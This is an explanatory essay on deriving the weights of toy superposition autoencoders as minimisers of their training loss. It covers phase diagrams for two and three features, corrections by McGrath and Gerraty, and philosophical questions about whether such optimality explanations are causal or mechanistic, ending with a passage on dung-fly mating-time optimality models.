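# Explaining trained networks by solving their training objective: loss-optimal analyses of toy networks

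## Features, sparse inputs and the toy autoencoder

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training sets those weights so that the function does well at some task. Researchers who want to understand a trained network usually start from the finished weights and try to work out what they compute. For some very small networks, they can instead calculate which weights would do the task best and compare them with the weights that training produced. This second approach gives a *loss-optimal explanation*, which derives a network's structure as a minimiser of its training loss.

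Many of these derivations concern a small model that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The model compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list and is trained to reconstruct the original from it. It is simple enough to analyze by hand, yet it reproduces a puzzling property of large networks, in which individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

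### Loss, and where training stops

The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a network does, for instance the squared difference between its output and the right answer. The *population loss* is the expected loss over all possible inputs, while a real training run uses only the average over a sample. Researchers can generate as much synthetic data as they like, so with such data the sample average can be very close to the population loss.

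Training nearly always uses some form of gradient descent. At each step, a computer calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Because each step uses only the slopes at the current weights, the procedure can stop at any *critical point*, a setting of the weights where every slope is zero. The *global minimum* has the lowest loss anywhere. A *local minimum* has the lowest loss in its own neighbourhood, which may still be high. At a *saddle point*, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, and descent can become very slow nearby. Training runs also end because someone fixed the number of steps in advance.

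So it is one claim that certain weights minimise the loss, and another that training produces them. A loss-optimal explanation needs both.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a dog's ear here". The term has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", but admitted that this is slightly circular. In the toy models, a feature is one coordinate of the input vector, which avoids the problem.

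Most features are *sparse*, meaning absent from most inputs. For example, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, and few patches of a photograph contain a dog's ear. The *activation probability* p is the chance that a feature is nonzero on a given input, and the *sparsity* is S = 1 − p. Features also differ in *importance* I, the weight of a feature's error in the loss.

A layer of m neurons holds m numbers at a time, which one can picture as a point in m-dimensional space. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Reading a network would be fairly easy if each neuron tracked only one. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short descriptions of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI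 language model. Only 5,203 neurons had descriptions that accounted for more than half of their variance, though a neuron can fail that test for reasons other than polysemanticity.

Neurons can become polysemantic without any loss of information. If two neurons each represent one feature and the feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. The feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, while the angles between feature directions do not.

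In *superposition*, the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Since m dimensions have room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, some of the feature directions must overlap, and no rotation can undo this. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of another, an error known as *interference*. A layer could hold many overlapping directions from which nothing useful could be recovered, so Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also require that some decoder can recover the value of each feature from the layer to within a stated tolerance.

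### The model

The toy autoencoder has n features and m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n. Each input coordinate xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. A matrix W with one column Wᵢ per feature maps the input to the hidden vector h = Wx. The transpose of the same matrix maps h back up, a bias b shifts the result, and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, gives the output:

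x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss is the squared error weighted by importance, Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs.

The input x represents the activity of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. The hidden vector h represents the layer that a researcher would actually observe in a real network, which has fewer neurons than features, and the column Wᵢ is the direction in that layer that carries feature i. The readout through Wᵀ and the ReLU represents the next layer, which has to pick out individual features in order to use them. Importance represents how much a feature would help with the real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that classifies dog breeds but of little use to most others. The bias can output the average value of a feature that the network does not store, and a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference from stored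 features.

Some of these choices are conveniences. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution arbitrary, and they use one matrix to encode and decode partly to make clear which direction belongs to a feature. In a linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU, sharing the matrix does not raise the minimum loss, according to *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026). *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) proves that if the encoder and decoder matrices are trained separately with a penalty on large weights, they are transposes of each other at every critical point. A more serious simplification is that the model only stores and reconstructs features, without computing anything from them.

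### The linear version, solved

Without the ReLU the output is WᵀWx + b, and one can solve the problem completely. The best bias, as Prieto and colleagues note, makes the average output equal the average input, so only the fluctuations around the average matter. The fluctuation in output i is |Wᵢ|² times that of feature i, plus Wᵢ·Wⱼ times that of every other feature j. The features are independent and have the same variance v = p/3 − p²/4, so the squared errors simply add up:

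L = v × [ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)² ]

Elhage and colleagues call the first term *feature benefit*. It is zero for a feature whose column has length 1 and equals Iᵢ for a feature that the network does not represent. The second term is interference, which adds to the loss whenever two columns are not perpendicular, whatever the sign of their overlap. Sparsity changes only the factor v in front, so the best weights are the same for sparse and dense data.

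Those best weights give the m most important features mutually perpendicular columns of length 1 and set every other column to zero. The remaining loss is v times the total importance of the dropped features. One of the paper's examples has 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The best linear network then drops 15 features, which together hold about 17 per cent of the total importance.

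This is a version of principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most and discards the rest. A linear autoencoder with ordinary squared error does the same thing at its optimum. Here importance takes the place of variance, because the bracket above equals the loss of an unweighted linear autoencoder on data in which feature i has variance Iᵢ.

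Training could get stuck short of the optimum if the loss had local minima that were not global. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) studied the case with separate encoder and decoder weights. They showed that if the data vary in every direction, every critical point other than the projection onto the top principal components is a saddle, so every local minimum is global. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that local minima are global for linear networks of any depth.

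Neither theorem covers the toy model, because its encoder and decoder share weights. Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders*, show that this sharing can matter. If the data do not vary in some directions, large weights that point only in those directions form a local minimum that is not global. In the limit of very large networks, training from large random weights can move towards this minimum.

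The toy model escapes this trap as long as every importance is above zero, and the reason takes only a few lines. Let u be a unit vector that the map WᵀW returns multiplied by some number a. At a critical point, setting the gradient to zero gives

a(1 − a) × Σᵢ Iᵢuᵢ² = 0

The sum is positive, so a must be 0 or 1, and the network either passes such a direction through in full or deletes it. In the trap, the corresponding sum is zero, so a can take other values. If all importances differ, the rest of the gradient condition forces these directions to line up with single features, so every critical point stores at most m features, in perpendicular directions. Suppose a critical point stores feature i but leaves out a more important feature j. Rotating i's direction toward j by an angle θ changes the pair's contribution to the loss to Iᵢ sin²θ + Iⱼ cos²θ, which falls as θ increases from zero.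 If a dimension is still empty, using it to store a missing feature lowers the loss, even if the feature is stored only weakly. The only minima therefore store the m most important features. When several features are equally important, mixtures of them can do equally well, so the minimum is no longer a single arrangement, but its loss is still the lowest possible.

Baldi and Hornik acknowledged that gradient descent could in theory stall at a saddle, though simulations made this look unlikely. In a related conference paper, Baldi added that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape because fewer directions lead down from them. *Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning* (2013) derives the resulting pattern in deep linear networks, in which long plateaus are followed by rapid drops in error. A run that ends on a plateau may leave out features that the optimum includes. Given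 enough steps, though, the optimum does predict the trained network here, and the linear models that Elhage and colleagues trained did store the top m features.

All this assumes that features are independent. Prieto and colleagues point out that if features are correlated, so that the data vary in only m dimensions, a linear autoencoder can recover more than m features from overlapping directions. Interference then helps reconstruction. In their experiments with data on which words appear in Wikipedia passages, for example, the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

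### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU back in place, sparsity affects more than the scale of the loss. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active at once. If 20 features are each active one time in a hundred, about nine in ten of the inputs that are not entirely blank contain exactly one active feature, so the one-feature case dominates. Take an input where feature i equals 1 and the rest are zero. Summed over the choice of i, the loss is

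Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The two terms are again feature benefit and interference. But now, if Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative and the bias is zero, the ReLU sets the unwanted output to zero, which is the correct value for an inactive feature, so negative interference adds nothing to the loss.

Three equally important features in two dimensions illustrate the difference. Their directions can be placed 120 degrees apart, each with length 1, so that every pair has an overlap of −1/2. Under the linear formula, this triangle has a loss of 1.5 in units of v, whereas storing two features and dropping the third gives a loss of 1. Shrinking the triangle can also reduce its loss to 1, the minimum under this formula. With a ReLU and one active feature, the original triangle has zero loss, because the active feature is recovered exactly and the ReLU sets the other two outputs, which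 are negative, to zero.

Reconstruction is worse when several features are active together. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore lowers the loss only when simultaneous activations are rare enough.

Training results agree with this. With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that a network trained on dense data stored the top two features at right angles, as a linear network would. At 80 per cent sparsity, the network stored four features as two *antipodal pairs*, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31. The ReLU alone does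 not remove this overlap, so the network also needs a negative bias.

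## Two features in one dimension: a phase diagram worked out by hand

The pentagon is hard to analyze because five directions and five biases can all vary at once. The smallest network that can use superposition has two features and one hidden dimension, and much of its calculation fits on a page. Elhage and colleagues used this case to study what happens to an "extra" feature when the network has no spare dimension for it. The first feature has importance 1, the extra feature has importance I, and each is active with probability p.

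The hidden layer is now a single number, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(w₁h + b₁) and ReLU(w₂h + b₂). Elhage and colleagues compared three choices of weights. With W = [1, 0], the network stores only the first feature, and with W = [0, 1], it stores only the second, extra feature. With W = [1, −1], it stores both as an antipodal pair, so h = x₁ − x₂. The loss formulas are in an accompanying notebook rather than the paper, but we can derive them in a few steps.

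### What each choice costs

With W = [1, 0], the first output equals x₁ exactly, so all the loss comes from the extra feature, whose output is the same constant for every input. Without a bias, that constant is zero and the error is x₂². The square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, and the feature is active with probability p, so the loss is I·p/3. The best bias outputs the feature's average value, p/2, which leaves only the variance:

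I(p/3 − p²/4)

Dropping the first feature instead costs the same without the factor I.

For the antipodal pair with zero biases, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are correct. Suppose instead that x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2. The outputs are then 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The same holds for any two active features. The smaller of two independent uniform numbers has an average square of 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the loss is

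(1 + I)p²/6

For small p, dropping a feature adds loss proportional to p, while sharing the dimension adds loss proportional to p². Sharing therefore gives a lower loss once features are rare enough, however unimportant the extra feature is.

### Drawing the boundaries

Setting the formulas equal gives the borders of the phase diagram. With the best bias for a dropped feature, the antipodal pair has a lower loss than dropping the extra feature when p < 4I/(2 + 5I), and a lower loss than dropping the first feature when p < 4/(5 + 2I). The first condition is stricter if I is below 1, and the second if I is above 1. At I = 1, both conditions become p < 4/7, or about 0.57.

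Three regions meet at that point. The antipodal region lies below it, where features are sparse. Its upper edge falls on both sides of that point as the importances become less equal, to p ≈ 0.44 when one feature is twice as important as the other and p = 0.16 when the ratio is ten. Above this edge, the network should keep the more important feature, so the line I = 1 separates the other two regions.

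The threshold of 4/7 is specific to uniform features and a network with a bias. Without a bias, dropping a feature at I = 1 gives a loss of p/3 and the antipodal pair gives p²/3, so the pair has the lower loss at every p below 1. Shi and colleagues made the same comparison for features that are either 1 or 0. Dropping one then gives a loss of p and the antipodal pair gives 2p², so the threshold is 1/2. They also point out that predicting the dropped feature's mean instead of zero would reduce the loss from dropping it to p − p² and the threshold to 1/3.

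### A jump in the weights, a kink in the loss

Along the line I = 1, the antipodal pair has loss p²/3, which is lower than the loss of dropping a feature when p is small. The two losses meet at p = 4/7, where both are about 0.109, and beyond that point dropping a feature gives the lower loss. The minimum loss is continuous at the crossing, but its slope falls abruptly from about 0.38 to about 0.05. One of the optimal weights also jumps there from magnitude 1 to zero.

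Physicists call this kind of change a *first-order* phase transition. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which two local minima coexist and the global minimum jumps from one to the other when their values become equal. After the jump, the old minimum is no longer the lowest, but it can remain a stable local minimum.

Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" loosely, for any discontinuous change, whereas the strict sense in physics requires an infinitely large system. Here it refers to a change in the optimum as the data change, not to a sudden improvement partway through a training run, which people also call a phase change.

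Elhage and colleagues found another crossing with five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active 5 per cent of the time, the best arrangement was a regular pentagon. They then made one feature rarer. At first the pentagon only changed shape, with the other features moving towards the rare one. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped had a lower loss than the pentagon. They could see the two loss curves cross because they plotted the worse solutions as well as the best.

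Some changes in a network's best structure are continuous rather than abrupt. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow networks, some features had almost no weight. As the hidden layer became wider, the fraction of represented features rose continuously until it reached 1. Physicists would still call this a phase transition, because the fraction stops changing at a definite width.

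### Training networks for every point on the diagram

To compare the calculation with trained networks, Elhage and colleagues varied the extra feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the activation probability from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks for each combination, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured each point by the length of the extra feature's weight vector and by how much the feature shared its dimension. The map has the same three regions as the theoretical one, with mostly abrupt borders and a blurry patch around the point where the regions meet.

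This is good evidence that the three solutions are the right ones over most of the map, but weaker evidence for exactly where the borders lie. Near a border, two solutions have almost the same loss, so different runs can easily end in different solutions, and averaging nine runs mixes them. Keeping only the lowest-loss run of the ten would have been closer to a test of the optimum. Elhage and colleagues did this in their pentagon experiments, where they found gradient descent especially unreliable.

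Researchers at DeepMind and at Redwood Research replicated both the two-feature diagram and the three-feature one below. The Redwood group found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, and later worked out a six-feature diagram for a model with a quadratic activation. The tutorial *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* trains the two-feature network with biases and equal importances. At p = 0.2 the two weights have opposite signs, as predicted for p below 4/7. On fully dense data the network instead learns a solution like that of a linear network, for which many directions are equally good.

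### Three features in two dimensions

The next case adds a third feature and a second dimension. Two features have importance 1 and the extra one has importance I. A two-dimensional layer has to ignore one direction in the three-dimensional space of inputs, and Elhage and colleagues labelled each candidate by the direction it ignores. With columns of length 1, and a bias only for a dropped feature, the costs follow from the two-feature case:

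| What the network does | Ignored direction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the extra feature | [0, 0, 1] | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drops one of the other features | [1, 0, 0] | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Pairs the extra feature with another | [0, 1, 1] | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| Pairs the other two features | [1, 1, 0] | p²/3 |

For I below 1, the border is the same as before, because the choice is again between dropping the extra feature and pairing it with a feature of importance 1. For I above 1, the extra feature gets its own dimension at every p. The other two features either share a dimension or one of them is dropped, depending only on whether p is below 4/7. With one hidden dimension, even an extra feature of importance 10 has to share when p is below 0.16. The trained networks again appeared to switch abruptly between strategies.

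Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth candidate, which ignores the direction [1, 1, 1] and puts all three features in joint superposition. For equal features this is a triangle, with the feature directions 120 degrees apart. Whether the triangle beats an antipodal pair depends on how the features are distributed, although elsewhere in the paper they say that the triangle is unsurprisingly optimal for three equally important and equally sparse features.

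Suppose all columns have length 1 and all biases are zero. For uniform features, the triangle's average squared error is 1/8 when two features are active and 1/2 when all three are. Its expected loss is (3p² + p³)/8, which is always more than the p²/3 of one antipodal pair and one dedicated dimension. For on/off features, the triangle's expected loss is 3(p² + p³)/2, against 2p² for the pair, so the triangle is better when p is below 1/3. The omission therefore does no harm for uniform features in this simple comparison, but the calculation was needed to show that.

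### Solutions missing from the list

Comparing candidate solutions can only identify the best one on the list, and Tom McGrath of DeepMind showed that the list for the two-feature case was incomplete. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, he calculated the expected loss exactly for every choice of w₁ and w₂, leaving out the biases. He treated inputs containing zeros separately from the rest and replaced each ReLU with an integral over only the inputs that make its argument positive. This gave him the whole loss surface, so he could look for its minima directly.

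McGrath found minima that resembled the listed candidates, and another with both weights close to 1/√2. This one occurs when features are dense and both are important, and he called it the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised such a minimum could be a solution without correlated features.

In this solution, both weights equal 1/√2 and each output is the average of the two features, (x₁ + x₂)/2. Each output is therefore wrong by half the difference between the features. At I = 1 the total loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as the loss from dropping a feature and outputting its mean. The solution is useful in a network without biases because it makes each output correct on average, which a bias would usually do. It has a lower loss than the antipodal pair when p exceeds 4/7.

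| Solution at I = 1 | Loss at p = 0.1 | Loss at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature dropped, no bias | 0.0333 | 0.2667 |
| One feature dropped, best bias | 0.0308 | 0.1067 |
| Antipodal pair, weights 1 and −1, no bias | 0.0033 | 0.2133 |
| Both weights 1/√2, no bias | 0.0308 | 0.1067 |

The antipodal pair's loss is about one ninth of the new solution's at p = 0.1, but twice the new solution's at p = 0.8. Someone who compared only the original three candidates without a bias would choose the antipodal pair at p = 0.8 and get both the structure and the loss wrong.

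Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, solved the bias-free case with equal importances completely. Apart from the maximum at zero, the only critical points are McGrath's solution and an antipodal pair, each with its mirror image under a change of sign. Dropping a feature is not on the list. One can see why by moving from [1, 0] to [cos θ, sin θ], which changes the loss to

p/3 − (p²/4) sin 2θ

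This falls as soon as θ increases from zero and is lowest at 45 degrees, which is McGrath's solution. So two of the three original candidates are not even critical points in the bias-free model.

The third candidate needs a small correction. In Gerraty's solution the antipodal weights are slightly larger than 1, which makes up for some of the signal lost when both features are active. They are about 1.007 at p = 0.1 and 1.12 at p = 0.8, where the correction lowers the loss from 0.213 to 0.200. It also moves the crossing from p = 0.571 to p = 0.582. Both solutions are local minima at every sparsity, so the change is first-order, with the global minimum switching from one to the other at the crossing.

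It also means that training can settle in the wrong minimum. In this model, gradient descent with small steps cannot leave the region where both weights are between 0 and √2, so a run that starts there ends at McGrath's solution even when p = 0.1. McGrath noted more generally that, near a transition, far fewer starting points may lead to the global minimum than to a worse local one.

The original list is still wrong when the biases are restored. With weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 and both biases set to p/2, the network without its ReLU would have a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping a feature. The ReLU replaces every negative output with zero. Since the features are never negative, each replacement reduces the error, and some occur whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. Dropping a feature is therefore never the best solution for such data when the features are equally important. At p = 0.8,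 the loss falls only slightly, from 0.1067 to 0.1063.

The difference is larger near the supposed transition. At p = 4/7, where the listed candidates tie at a loss of 0.109, weights of 0.87 and −0.87 with biases of 0.14 give a loss of 0.098. Neither of the networks that the theoretical diagram places on either side of the transition is therefore optimal at that point.

A short list of fixed weights will always produce jumps, because it contains no intermediate weights. McGrath found that some of the transitions in his exact calculation were smooth, with the minimum moving gradually through weight space as the sparsity changed, and he took this to explain the blurry patch in the trained diagram. The switch between the antipodal pair and his new solution appeared to be discontinuous, in agreement with Gerraty's calculation. For the network with biases, which Elhage and colleagues trained, the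 tie at 4/7 does not establish whether the optimum jumps there.

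## What an explanation from minimal loss claims

The calculations so far rank weights by their loss. None of them involves a particular training run, so on their own they cannot explain why any actual network looks as it does. The full argument has four premises, in which G stands for some structure such as "the two weights have opposite signs":

1. Training lowered this loss, on data from this distribution.
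2. The network could have had any of the weights in this set, and no others.
3. Every minimiser of the loss in that set has structure G.
4. Training ended at or near one of those minimisers.

It follows that the network has G. A loss-optimal explanation also claims that the network has G *because* G minimises the loss.

The clearest example is the two-feature network without biases, for which Gerraty found every critical point. When the features are equally important and each is active 10% of the time, the antipodal pair, with weights of about 1 and −1, has the lowest loss. Here G is the property that the weights have opposite signs.

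### What each premise needs

In a toy model it is easy to check which loss training used, because the researcher wrote it and generated the data, but the analyst may still leave out a term. Many training programs add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay. If the penalty is λ(w₁² + w₂²), an antipodal pair with weights of 1 and −1 adds 2λ to the loss, while McGrath's solution, with two equal weights of 1/√2, adds only λ. Minimising the loss again with the penalty included shows that equal weights give a lower total loss than the pair once λ exceeds about 0.045. Above about 0.072, the best network has both weights at zero. These are strong penalties, since a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only 0.067, but a derivation that ignored such a penalty would get the sign of a weight wrong.

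The architecture fixes the set of possible weights, but the full loss is often too hard to minimise over that whole set. Analysts therefore search a smaller family, which may not contain the best network. The short list of candidates for the two-feature diagram had this defect, and analyses of much larger models can have it too. Guo and colleagues found unrepresented features in narrow networks. They say that earlier analyses of large toy networks had ruled these out by giving every feature its own direction. They therefore enlarged the family to allow a group of features with no weight, and calculated how big that group should be.

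Their predictions fit the trained networks well, but this doesn't prove that the derived optimum is correct, because even a hundred training runs may all have missed the same better solution. A trained network with a lower loss than the derived optimum does show that the derivation is wrong or too approximate. Guo and colleagues found trained losses slightly below their prediction when every feature was represented, and they attribute the gap to the finite size of the networks.

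Even a complete search may find several minimisers, and then the choice of G matters a lot. The two-feature network has two minimisers, one with the positive weight on the first feature and one with it on the second. The weights have opposite signs in both, so the loss can explain the opposite signs but not why the first feature, say, got the positive weight.

Training rarely reaches a minimum exactly, so the explanation holds only if networks with nearly minimal loss also have G. The margin is wide at p = 0.1, where the lowest loss is 0.0033 and networks whose weights share a sign have a loss of at least 0.0308. Any run that ends below 0.0308 must therefore have produced opposite signs. At p = 0.57 the corresponding losses are 0.105 and 0.109, so a run could end within 4 per cent of the lowest possible loss with weights that share a sign.

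A proof about the loss can't show where training ended, so one has to compare the loss of trained networks with the derived minimum. For instance, if the two-feature network starts from small weights with random signs, half of the runs start with matching signs and therefore end at McGrath's solution.

All four premises could also be true and the "because" still false. If someone set the weights to their optimal values by hand and then started training, training would change nothing. It would end at a minimiser and the network would have G, but it would have G because someone set the weights that way. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, makes a related point about optimality models in biology. He argues that showing a strategy is the best available does not explain why a population has it unless the model also includes assumptions about why one should expect the best strategy.

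For networks, the assumption is that training tends towards the minimum, so a different minimum would have led to a different trained network. A single network cannot provide much evidence for this. The phase diagrams of Elhage and colleagues are better evidence, because the trained structures changed with the data in broadly the predicted way.

### Claims that are easy to confuse with it

Researchers often study a network by changing one part and seeing how the output changes. Suppose only the second feature is active, with value 0.6. In a network with weights 1 and −1, the hidden number is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6. Setting the second weight to zero makes both outputs zero, which shows that this weight carries the second feature. The same change makes both outputs zero in a network that stopped at McGrath's solution, so the experiment shows what a part does whether or not the network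 is optimal.

One can also explain a structure by the path that training took. Here, the starting signs are part of the reason any given network has an antipodal pair. The loss explains why the pair is the better of the two places where training can settle, but we need the path to explain why a particular run settled there. If a run ended at McGrath's solution, the explanation has to come mostly from the path, because that structure is not optimal at p = 0.1.

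Existence proofs are weaker than either. Elhage and colleagues cite two of them as reasons to think superposition plausible. The first shows that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into m dimensions grows exponentially with m. The second, from *compressed sensing*, shows that one can often reconstruct a sparse vector from a much shorter vector of measurements. Neither result involves a training loss, so a layer might have room for a million directions but reach its lowest loss using a thousand. The reconstruction may also need more computation than the toy model's simple decoder can do. Elhage and colleagues therefore use compressed sensing to put an upper limit on superposition rather than to predict how much there will be.

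Good performance does not show that a network is optimal either. At p = 0.1, McGrath's solution has less than half the loss of a network that always outputs zero, and someone who did not know the minimum loss could easily take it for a success. Inferring a network's structure from its performance is just as risky. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that a system's inputs and outputs are not enough evidence to tell what mechanism connects them. A language model might match human scores on a test by different means than people use, such as memorising word patterns that go with the right answers.

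### Is the explanation causal?

A loss-optimal explanation lets us work out what would have happened in other circumstances without following the training process. For example, if the features had been active 80 per cent of the time, the antipodal pair would no longer have been the optimum, and the best bias-free network would have had two equal weights.

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation centres on what-if questions about *interventions*, which are changes to one thing that leave the rest alone. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. An explanation should then let us say how things would have differed under such interventions. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (2018), Woodward considers how to loosen these requirements to allow non-causal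 explanations. One option is to keep the what-if questions but accept answers that do not describe interventions. Another is to accept generalisations that are true for mathematical reasons. A third is to count information about what makes no difference as explanatory.

Rice argues that many optimality models in biology explain without describing causes. They derive the best strategy from constraints and trade-offs, without reference to earlier events. He also doubts that anyone could intervene on a trade-off by itself, because the averages in it depend on many interconnected causes in the population that would be very hard to change separately.

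This second argument has less force for toy networks. A researcher can change p, leave everything else as it was and train again. If the resulting structure changes, then by the interventionist test the sparsity of the data is a cause of it. But nobody can intervene on the mathematical fact that the pair has the lowest loss at p = 0.1. A loss-optimal explanation therefore seems to combine a causal claim, that the data and the loss shape the trained weights, with a mathematical result about which weights minimise that loss. Whether the whole counts as causal depends largely on whether a causal explanation has to trace a process, because a loss-optimal explanation leaves out the steps between the initial and trained weights.

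Leaving out the details of training history can be informative if they make no difference to the result. Philosophers of biology use the term *equilibrium explanation* when many different histories would have led to the same end. The linear autoencoder comes close to this case, since all its minima are equally good. The two-feature network does not, because the signs of its starting weights matter. Either way, a network can have both a causal and a non-causal explanation. Bokulich (2018) argues in *Searching for Noncausal Explanations in a Sea of Causes* that the two are compatible accounts of a single phenomenon.

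David Marr (1982), who studied vision, made a related distinction between three levels of analysis for information-processing systems. The *computational* level concerns the goal of a computation and why its strategy suits that goal. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations and steps, and the *implementation* level concerns the physical machinery. At the algorithmic level, when one feature of the antipodal pair is active, the sign of the hidden number shows which one and its size shows how strongly. At the computational level, this code suits the task because the features rarely occur together. A loss-optimal explanation belongs mainly to the computational level, although it also derives a fact about the representation.

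### Whether it counts as mechanistic interpretability

People usually class work on toy models as *mechanistic interpretability*. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of that term. The narrow technical use means finding the causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output through its intermediate representations. It excludes non-causal methods, such as merely describing how representations are structured. The broader technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to work from a particular research community, and the other to all interpretability research in AI.

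*Toy Models of Superposition* is mechanistic interpretability in every sense of the term except the narrow technical one. It studies weights and representations, and Chris Olah, who coined the term, is a co-author. It falls outside the narrow sense because deriving the lowest-loss weights does not trace how an input becomes an output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a strict definition of explanation with four conditions. An explanation must concern the network itself and not the software around it ("model-level"), refer to real entities ("ontic"), trace every step of a causal chain ("causal-mechanistic") and make testable predictions ("falsifiable"). They contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with those that cite a purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", and those that cite a general law,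 such as "metals expand when heated".

By this standard, a loss-optimal explanation meets two of the conditions, because it concerns the network itself and anyone can test it by training more networks. It fails the causal-mechanistic condition and shares something with both of the contrasting types. The ontic condition is harder to judge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation by Varma and colleagues (2023), which appeals to the "efficiency" of different circuits in a network, is not ontic because it rests on a hypothesised measure. The loss is more real than that measure, since a training program computes it. But the program computes the loss on samples, whereas the derivations use the population loss, which is an idealisation.

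Other papers define the term differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the field into two steps, finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour and then interpreting that part, and uses the term only for the second. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes a broader view, adopting the advice from philosophy of science to look "down, around and up" for mechanisms. It also argues against sharply separating the study of a network's inner workings from the study of its behaviour.

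The label matters less than what an optimality argument adds once the mechanism is known. Ayonrinde and Jaburi attach no value judgement to the label, and they think that work outside their definition could be useful in its own right or as an input to mechanistic work. For the two-feature network, the formulas for the hidden number and the two outputs describe the mechanism completely, and they are equally correct for the antipodal pair and for McGrath's solution. They do not explain why equally important features should end up with opposite signs, or what would change if the features were active more often. The optimality argument can explain both if its premises hold.

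An explanation from minimal loss also covers many cases with one calculation. Gerraty's solution gives the best weights for the bias-free network at every sparsity, while studying trained networks individually would require a new analysis for each. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count simplicity, the use of general principles and the ability to connect separate observations among the virtues of a good explanation. They find that current interpretability methods often neglect all three. An optimality argument could help with that, but it cannot replace the study of individual networks. In this example, someone who relied on the derived optimum would misdescribe the perfectly good mechanism in half of the randomly started runs.

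## Optimality and equilibrium explanations in evolutionary biology

Biologists explained traits as optima long before anyone explained network weights that way. They faced the same difficulty, which is that a trait can be the best one available and still be present for some reason other than its advantages. Much of their debate has been about what a derived optimum explains and what evidence would establish that explanation.

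### How long a dung fly should mate

In 1978 the biologist Geoff Parker tried to explain why male dung flies copulate for 36 minutes on average. As Rice recounts, Parker found by experiment that a male fertilises more eggs the longer he copulates, but that each extra minute adds fewer than the one before. Females mate with several males, and the second of two males fertilises about 80 per cent of the eggs, so a male guards the female before he looks for another. Searching and guarding together took 156 minutes on average.

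If copulation lasts c minutes, the whole cycle lasts 156 + c. Let g(c) be the average number of eggs that a male fertilises in that time. The best duration maximises his eggs per minute over the cycle:

g(c) / (156 + c)

The maximum occurs when g′(c) = g(c)/(156 + c), that is, when one more minute with this female gains him only as much as an average minute of the whole cycle. For the curve Parker measured, the maximum is at 41 minutes.

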